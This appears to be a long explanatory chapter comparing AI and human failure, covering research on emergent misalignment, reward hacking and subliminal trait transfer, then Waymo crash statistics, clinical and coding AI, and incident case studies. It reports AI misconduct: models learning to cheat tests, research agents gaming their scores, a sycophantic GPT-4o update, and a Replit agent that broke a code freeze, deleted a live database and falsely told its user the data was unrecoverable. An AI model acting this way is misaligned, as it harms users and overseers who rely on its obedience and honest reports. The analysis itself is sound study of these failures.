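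A model can learn to cheat even when only a small share of its training examples show cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) tested openly available models on a task that separately checks whether a program passes its tests and whether its mathematics is correct, so cheating could be identified exactly. The models learned to cheat when 1% of the examples in the first stage of training showed it. Reinforcement learning then made cheating more common and spread it to other kinds of task. A company that trains a model on another model's solutions could therefore inadvertently teach it to cheat, even if very few of those solutions contain cheating.

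Anthropic has responded with inoculation prompting, which means stating in the training examples that the behaviour is allowed. This resembles the comparison in which users openly asked for insecure code, and it has the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues found that it stopped misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but that a sentence similar in form to the added statement could bring them back, even if it meant the opposite. The problem was smaller when the model had written its own training examples or the examples included reasoning.

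### Traits that pass through numbers

Training data can also carry a trait that no reader would notice in it, an effect that Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a researcher tells one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats, and has it continue sequences of numbers. The researcher then fine-tunes a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chooses cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

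van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the original claims and added new traits, such as preferences for particular actors and politicians, and a new task, generating chess moves. The effect varied in strength between traits and tasks, and one model showed almost none. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports transmission in all eight of the new tasks its researchers tried. They also found a direction in the student's parameter changes that carried the trait. Removing it weakened the trait without harming the student's performance on the task.

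Removing suspicious examples is less promising. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), filtering the data by meaning is not enough to keep malicious traits out. The review adds that the effect does not appear when teacher and student come from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carry information that only a closely related network picks up. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites newer work in which ordinary text, unlike numbers, carried a trait between different types of model. Its own experiments trained each model in a chain on the output of the one before. Traits that reached the first student faded slowly but were still present in later generations.

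The effect may depend on the training method, as the title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* indicates. OpenAI does not publish details of how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check this for the GPT models in which Cloud and his colleagues found the effect most reliably. If the effect is general, models have another way to acquire shared failures, since a fault in one teacher model could reach every student model trained on its output.

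### Explaining and predicting the spread

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why training on bad advice about one subject leads to bad advice on others. They used a second network to separate this activity into about 2.1 million features, and looked for those that became more active after such training. One appeared to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the chains of thought of some reasoning models. On this account, a model has learned to imitate many characters, and training on bad advice makes a malicious one more likely to appear whatever the subject.

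Li, Dai and colleagues dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's internal activity on each test question and its average activity on the training examples. The smaller the distance, the more harmful the model's answer was after fine-tuning. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

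Their other experiments also suggest that the damage depends on the particular training data:

- Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.
- A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the direction in its internal activity that they had linked to this misalignment cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction they had found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

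The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of bad training strengthens the same evil character. But Li and his colleagues tested different models from those Wang's team tested, and GPT-4o may work differently.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues likewise predicted alignment scores from activity they had measured before fine-tuning. If this holds up, side effects are easier to predict than the complex-systems argument suggests, because a developer could calculate in advance which subjects are most at risk. But Li and colleagues averaged their results over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of the network that gave the best correlation, so predictions for a single question would be less accurate. Their method also ranks questions for a given model but doesn't predict how often the model will misbehave overall.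 Nobody has a reliable formula for that yet, as the disagreement about model size shows, and the first result surprised even the people who found it.

### How much corrective training repairs

Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code with 200 harmless examples, so the change appears shallow and easy to reverse. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that most of the rapid recovery in their own experiment depended on a difference in answer length. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples restored the model, and it stayed safe through the second round of risky training. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the repaired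 model became misaligned again when they repeated the risky training.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more serious problem with such repairs. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation, then asked the usual eight questions. In one version of the test, they also told the model to answer in a Python template, as in the coding examples.

| Insecure code in training data | GPT-4o, ordinary format | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, ordinary format | GPT-4.1, Python format |
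|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Nearly all of these models would have passed the ordinary test. The result was similar for models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations, which still gave misaligned answers when the question included cues related to code.

The trigger can be an everyday subject. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were recipes for fish with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when researchers asked it the eight ordinary questions 100 times each. From those results, a tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate on such questions was below about 0.4% (3/800). Yet when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip,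 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its biopsy reports should therefore include questions that resemble those reports when it tests the model's behaviour on other subjects.

Preventing the damage may work better than repairing it. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training and found that most learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. Stopping early would have avoided misalignment in five of the seven training runs that produced it, while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. OpenAI's service does not let customers stop partway, so the researchers made each training step much smaller for GPT-4o. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill.

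Betley and colleagues had been more pessimistic about early stopping, because their model kept getting better at its coding task after misalignment began. Early stopping also failed with reckless medical advice. All 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on such advice became misaligned before learning 90% of the task. This is less surprising, because advice that endangers patients is close to what their test counts as misaligned. Starting with a better-behaved model doesn't prevent misalignment either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models with different early training. Some misbehaved much less than others at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

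### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Developers may also be able to automate the search for repairs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten faults, including flattery, deception, cheating and confident claims about things the model does not know. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents could build on each other's results for up to 48 hours.

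A separate program scored every attempt on three to five tests of the fault and rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. These methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and in nearly all cases they reduced the fault in longer simulated conversations. But when the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the effects of narrow training can also fail to spread when developers want them to.

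Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs because the agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance or by building training data to imitate the test.

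These results support the argument that AI is easier to repair than people are. But "mitigated" means the faults were reduced, not removed. An automated search also works only on faults that people can already measure, and each of these faults had public tests that defined success. Emergent misalignment was not one of the ten, and Dubiński's team has shown how easily a model can pass the standard tests for it.

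### Whether people change in the same way

None of these researchers tested people, so their results cannot show that human minds are less prone to such side effects. Everyday experience is mixed. A clerk who gets used to padding his expenses may start lying to his manager about other things. But an actor who plays a murderer every night does not usually become violent, and a programmer who writes insecure code for a security course has no reason to change her opinion of humanity. As in the experiments, the reason for doing something seems to matter. These are only impressions, though, and are not comparable to a measured rate of 20% on eight questions.

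Researchers could run a rough equivalent with programmers. They could pay one group to put hidden flaws in code for several weeks without telling them why, pay another to write ordinary code, and then ask both the same unrelated questions. The comparison would still be weak, because the programmers would go home each evening to people who expect them to behave as usual, whereas fine-tuning changes a model's parameters directly, using only the training examples. Li and his colleagues also warn against explaining models' behaviour in human terms.

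Subliminal learning is even harder to compare with human learning. When a teacher model passes on a trait through number sequences, the transfer seems to require that teacher and student started as the same network, and no two people start with the same brain.

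## Failure rates of AI systems in use compared with people

To calculate how often an AI system fails at work, researchers need a count of failures and a measure of use, such as miles driven or patients seen. Laboratory tests and news stories about single failures don't give this rate. To compare it with people's, researchers need the same two numbers for people doing similar work in similar conditions. Data on self-driving taxis come closest to meeting these requirements. In medicine and software, people usually work alongside the AI, so its own error rate is harder to isolate.

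### Driverless taxis

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs driverless taxis in more than ten American cities. Its public safety record, *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
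|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

These rates include crashes that were another driver's fault. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the same distance, while its cars had about 180. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the figures are about 58 for human drivers and three for Waymo's cars.

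Waymo built the human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties, leaving out freeways. It gave more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others. It also raised the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that people don't report 32% of them. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82%. The other two rows of the table don't have this adjustment. Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers, including one from 2025 that covers 56.7 million miles.

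*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It uses the crash reports that self-driving car companies filed with the federal government from July 2021 to December 2024, when they had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. For each crash, the researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept in the analysis.

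Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203, so the rates would be equal only if the researchers had missed about 139 Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. The study is a preprint that has been submitted to a journal.

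In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than people's in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small. Waymo's own data show a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, more than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. The two studies count different crashes over different periods, and Streetsblog SF (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting to the police may explain the IIHS figure for San Francisco.

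### Objections to the human benchmark

Some critics say it is unfair to compare new cars full of costly sensors with the average car on the road, and they think the results mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Insurance claims partly answer this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, that compared claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for human-driven cars. Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than the newest ones, which have modern driver assistance. The age of the other cars therefore explains little of the gap.

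The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. There is no reliable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If impaired and distracted drivers caused half of all serious crashes but drove very few of the miles, the benchmark for everyone else would be about 0.1 serious crashes per million miles, still roughly ten times Waymo's rate.

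Empty cars also lower the injury rate of driverless cars, because they have nobody inside to hurt. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that 52.1% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the crashes that Jang compared with human ones, someone was injured in 28.1% of all driverless crashes but in 43.8% of those with passengers aboard. If Waymo's injury rate rose in the same proportion when every car carried a passenger, it would be about 1.04 per million miles, or 72% below the human benchmark. This estimate is rough, because Jang's data include another company's cars, and trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times. Some of the reduction in injuries from empty cars is a real benefit, since a taxi without a driver exposes one fewer person to each crash.

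According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and traffic jams. For example, crash rates do not include the many Waymo cars left stopped in the road by a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

Regulators have also found mistakes that a competent driver would rarely make. In 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began investigating Waymo cars that had hit gates, chains and other clearly visible objects. Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles in May 2025. The vehicles shared the fault, so a single update could correct it. A system can have faults of this kind even when its overall crash rate is very low, just as KataGo beat nearly everyone at Go until researchers found its weakness.

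Waymo's figures also measure more than the software. Its cars can request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, and the company limits them to city roads it has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Human drivers have to cope with whatever is on their route, including snow and unfamiliar country roads. The evidence is therefore strong for this taxi service, but much weaker for a self-driving car that must go wherever its owner wants.

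### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Human drivers in the United States have had about 1.1 to 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). For simplicity, this can be rounded to one per 100 million. The limit of about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure also applies to miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash before a tester could be 95% confident that its rate was lower than people's. Waymo has driven 271 million miles, slightly less than the 300 million needed.

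A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs many more miles to show that its rate differs from the human rate. If its true rate were one fifth of the human rate, it would need about 630 million miles for at least an 80% chance of showing this. If its rate were half the human rate, it would need about 2 billion, and if it were only 20% lower, about 14 billion. Waymo added 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion, and by then the company would have changed the software many times, so the early miles might be weak evidence about the version then in use.

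Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Serious injuries are more common, so they are a useful substitute. Waymo's cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But using serious injuries this way assumes that self-driving cars prevent deaths about as well as they prevent serious injuries. They might not if they seldom hit anything but sometimes respond badly after a collision. In 2023, for example, a self-driving car from another company, Cruise, dragged a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path.

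### AI in the clinic

Breast screening is one of the few medical tasks with a routine measure of missed cases. Doctors call a cancer an interval cancer if it is diagnosed after a clear mammogram but before the next screening. Some interval cancers are new, and others were already visible on the mammogram.

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other, an AI program scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas. The researchers published their results on interval cancers in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

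| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Screening with AI found more cancers and reduced the number of readings by radiologists by 44%. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial shows only that screening with AI was no worse at avoiding interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers found may have been slow-growing and would never have harmed the patient.

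A radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so it compared radiologists who used AI with radiologists who did not. It did not measure the error rate of the program on its own. A hospital that dropped the radiologist for low-risk scans would need new evidence.

A language model in a general clinic has a much broader task. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. For some clinicians, a model checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes, and the clinician decided how to respond. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

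Here the person does the work and the AI checks it for errors, which reverses the usual roles. A model that would be a poor doctor by itself can still reduce errors this way, because a clinician can ignore a bad warning. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the groups, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in the result.

### Code that people write with AI

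Software companies keep detailed records of their programmers' work, but errors in code are harder to count than crashes. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, which colleagues may review before somebody merges it into the product. If the merged change causes trouble, somebody can revert (undo) it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

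The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that were reverts did not rise. Pull request authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

The number of faults can rise sharply even if the share of faulty changes stays the same. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests in total, so if one change in 100 was bad both before and after, it would now have about three times as many bad changes. The researchers estimated that, per developer, bug fixes grew 2.6-fold and pull requests as a whole grew 1.8-fold. They could not tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or ones that AI had introduced.

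People were also checking less of the code. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled, and the company relied increasingly on automated review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI program | 19% | 84% |

Fewer checks can make a product look better than it is, because developers won't revert a faulty change until someone notices the fault. The researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that will be difficult to maintain. Developers may also have given AI the safer changes. The figures describe a whole company before and after it adopted AI, with people choosing the tasks and both people and programs checking the results.

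Whether organisations check AI-written code less depends on how researchers average the data. In the 224 organisations covered by *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI. The rate for those with AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source changes that people made with AI closed without an explicit review. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent wrote it.

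Projects that skip reviews seem to consider the risk. They merged 69% of agents' test changes without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. For changes by people, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type.

Review speed is also a poor guide to quality. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' changes merged faster than people's, although changes from four of the five agents attracted more comments. The researchers suggest that agents may get smaller and better-defined tasks.

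Studies of the code itself also disagree. He and colleagues cite research in which projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor sped up at first but accumulated more complex code, and another study in which programmers rewrote agents' code more often. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on code written with AI found it no harder to maintain. Complexity and rewriting are warning signs, but neither measures the number of defects. To compare AI with programmers directly, a company could take a random sample of changes by each, hide who wrote them, and have testers count the faults per thousand lines.

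### What incident databases can show

Incident databases are good at showing what kinds of failure happen because they collect cases from many places. The AI Incident Database gathers its cases mainly from news reports. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. AI could have become more dangerous, more people could have used it, or journalists could have paid more attention. Without a measure of use, nobody can tell which. If use had doubled, the number of reported incidents per use would have fallen by 22% (1.56/2 = 0.78).

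News reports also favour dramatic or funny failures. A chatbot that invents a court case may make headlines, but there is no record when an employee corrects a wrong figure in a summary. Databases that rely on the news therefore probably exaggerate how strange AI failures are compared with human ones, since nobody collects people's ordinary clerical mistakes in the same way.

Companies are legally required to report crashes to the federal database of self-driving incidents, so its counts depend less on publicity, but the raw total is still misleading. Jang started with 3,773 reports up to August 2026 and was left with 2,450 incidents after removing updates, duplicates and cases that did not belong, such as crashes in parking lots. Infobae reported that Waymo alone had 797 reported crashes in six months, but according to Waymo's data, 41% of its reported collisions changed neither vehicle's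 speed by as much as one mile per hour.

Most companies do not publish how far their cars drive, so Jang compared the mix of crash types instead of crash rates. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars than for human drivers, 0.19 to 0.56 times as large depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. Crashes in which one car turned across another's path also made up a smaller share, 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. In rear-end crashes, another driver usually hit the driverless car.

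The share of crashes that involve only one vehicle cannot show whether people or driverless cars are safer. Suppose that people have 100 crashes over some distance, and 20 of them involve only one vehicle. If driverless cars have 30 crashes over the same distance and three involve one vehicle, their share is 10%, half the human share. Their share would also be 10% if they had 300 crashes and 30 involved one vehicle, but they would then crash three times as often as people. Waymo's mileage is known, so crash rates can be used to compare its cars with people. In the IIHS study, their single-vehicle crash rate was 85% lower than people's.

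The towing entries can also mislead. In 791 crashes only the self-driving vehicle was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's was. Companies tow even barely scratched self-driving cars if they cannot resume driving themselves, so the difference does not show that these cars suffered worse damage. When Jang treated any towing as a sign of a serious crash, serious reversing crashes seemed 10.3 times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. When Jang counted only the towing of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

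The companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, but the model classified only seven of these that way. Jang attributes the difference to how the companies framed the events.

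Better records would solve part of the problem. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that researchers want self-driving crash reports to follow the standards of other federal databases, including established injury scales. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every description by hand will become impossible as the number of crashes grows. The federal government still does not require companies to report their mileage, so the public cannot turn crash counts into crash rates for any driverless service except Waymo's.

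## Five failures of working AI systems, step by step

Detailed reports on single failures often show how the trouble started and spread, while crash counts and records of undone code changes show only how often a system goes wrong. For four of the five failures below, the company that ran the system published its own account. In the other, an AI agent deleted a database, and most of the detail comes from the customer.

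The reports help test two predictions. If Perrow's theory fits AI, many AI failures should be normal accidents, in which small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, rather than plain faults that an ordinary check would have caught. If AI fails more strangely than people do, it should be hard to imagine a person in the same position doing the same thing.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

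OpenAI updates the models in ChatGPT every few months. Its engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

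During reinforcement learning, several reward signals determine an answer's score. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the model's memory of earlier conversations and its use of more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

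A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes cuts that lead by 1.2 points. With any one change, the honest answer still leads by 1.8 points, and with any two it leads by 0.6. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, so training makes flattery more common. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time or in pairs would see no problem.

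OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it, but none of the tests measured flattery. The model did well on the automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Managers chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call".

Staff watched how people used the model over the weekend, and the problem was clear by Sunday. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

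The way the changes combined resembles a normal accident, but the rest of the failure looks like a plain fault. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's written standards for its models discourage it, but staff did not test for it and set aside the one warning they had. This fits Kroll and colleagues' view that people usually know about a hazard before it causes a disaster. Coupling was also fairly loose, since staff could undo the update within days, although they could not undo any advice that users had already followed.

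People flatter for similar reasons. A doctor whose pay depended on patients' ratings might start prescribing whatever they asked for. But his colleagues would not all change in the same week, and a patient who distrusted him could ask one of them. ChatGPT users who asked GPT-4o for a second opinion in a new conversation would have gotten it from the same model, with the same tendency to flatter.

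### The agent that deleted a live database

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he was building an app for it by vibe coding, which means telling an AI agent what a program should do and letting the agent write the code. The agent came from the company Replit. SaaStr gives this sequence of events:

1. Replit kept an app's test data and live data in the same database, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent could change both.
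2. Lemkin ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the program. He repeated the order eleven times in capital letters, but Replit had no way to enforce it.
3. The agent looked up data and got empty results.
4. It ran commands that deleted the live database, with records on 1,206 executives and about as many companies.
5. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and he recovered the data himself.

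SaaStr describes the last step as deception. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer or might not have known how to restore the data. According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs", which supports the second explanation. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described a rollback feature covering database changes, but this information apparently did not reach the agent. Either way, the agent confidently told a customer something it had not checked.

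The agent also wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment". The network produced this apparent confession after the deletion, in the same way as any other text, so it is not a record of what caused the deletion.

Nothing stopped the deletion, and within three days Masad had announced that Replit would separate test and live databases automatically, make restoring data easier, and add a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and a postmortem. A news report in the AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted a complaint about it. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode can truly enforce a freeze.

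This was a plain fault. Deletion takes effect immediately, so the coupling was tight, but an engineer who knew that the agent sometimes ignored instructions and could delete customer data could have predicted the result. Even an agent that almost always obeys is not safe with such access. If such an agent ignored the freeze in one action out of 1,000, independently each time, it would have an 86% chance (1 − 0.999^2,000) of doing so at least once in 2,000 actions. Withholding permission to delete live data, the kind of limit Leveson recommends, would have prevented the accident.

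People delete live databases too. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, was working late to fix a fault when he ran a deletion command on the live server, thinking it was the backup. He stopped the command within seconds, but most of the data was already gone. A tired person could have caused the same damage as Replit's agent, but it is much harder to imagine a contractor reading the same order eleven times and still changing the code.

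### Three overlapping faults in Claude's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the models' answers had got worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the decline to three separate faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Anthropic fixed or reversed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdirected requests | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From September 4 |
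| Wrong setting on one type of chip | August 25 | Very unlikely words sometimes appeared, such as Thai in an English answer | September 2 |
| Hidden bug in a compiler, which translates code into instructions for chips | August 26 | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | September 4–12 |

The compiler bug was older, but a workaround had hidden it. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the program that chooses Claude's next word occasionally dropped the most probable one, so they added the workaround. They later found that parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and so gave different results for which word was most probable. In August 2025 they fixed this and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

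However, the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after the shortcut, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools on.

At first, only 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 were misdirected. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

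A small share of misrouted requests can affect many users because each user makes many requests. If every request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, a user who sent 45 would have a 30% chance of being affected at least once. In fact, after one request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next ones tended to go there too, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

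Anthropic gives several reasons why its staff took weeks to find the faults. The first complaints looked like the normal variation in user feedback. The company's tests did not show the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers. A language model's output also normally varies from run to run, which makes it harder to notice extra variation caused by a fault.

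Persistent complaints led Anthropic to investigate in late August. Its engineers corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public log of the incident, records that they had identified the causes by September 12.

The interactions here are much like those Perrow described. Two recent faults and an old one overlapped, a routine change made one of them worse, and a protective measure had hidden another. As at Three Mile Island, the symptoms misled the people trying to work out what was wrong. But the coupling was loose. The trouble built up over weeks, and engineers could undo each change without causing a disaster. Under Perrow's theory, a complex but loosely coupled system like this should have a good chance of recovery, and the engineers did restore it.

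The case is poor evidence that trained networks are more broken than minds, because all three faults were in the conventional software around the network, and Claude's parameters stayed the same. A payroll program that runs on several kinds of chip could have similar faults. A healthy person would notice if they put a Thai greeting in the middle of an English sentence, but some people produce wrong words without noticing after a stroke. In both Claude and these stroke patients, the knowledge may be largely intact, with the fault in turning it into words.

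### Waymo cars in a blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator a timeline of what happened to its driverless taxis:

- Noon: The first traffic lights failed. Waymo's cars treated them as four-way stops and crossed without notable trouble.
- 3 p.m.: Waymo began calling some cars back because its own buildings had lost power.
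- 5 p.m.: The cars were sending far more requests than usual to Waymo's remote staff. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them.
- 5:55 p.m.: Waymo suspended the service and tried to get its cars parked or back to the depot.

The city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, gave a different account at a public hearing, saying that problems with the cars started almost immediately that afternoon, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

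Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car needed outside help to continue, though some had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counted at least 63 retrievals. It also wrote that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but according to Waymo's filing, that is roughly the number of stops. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

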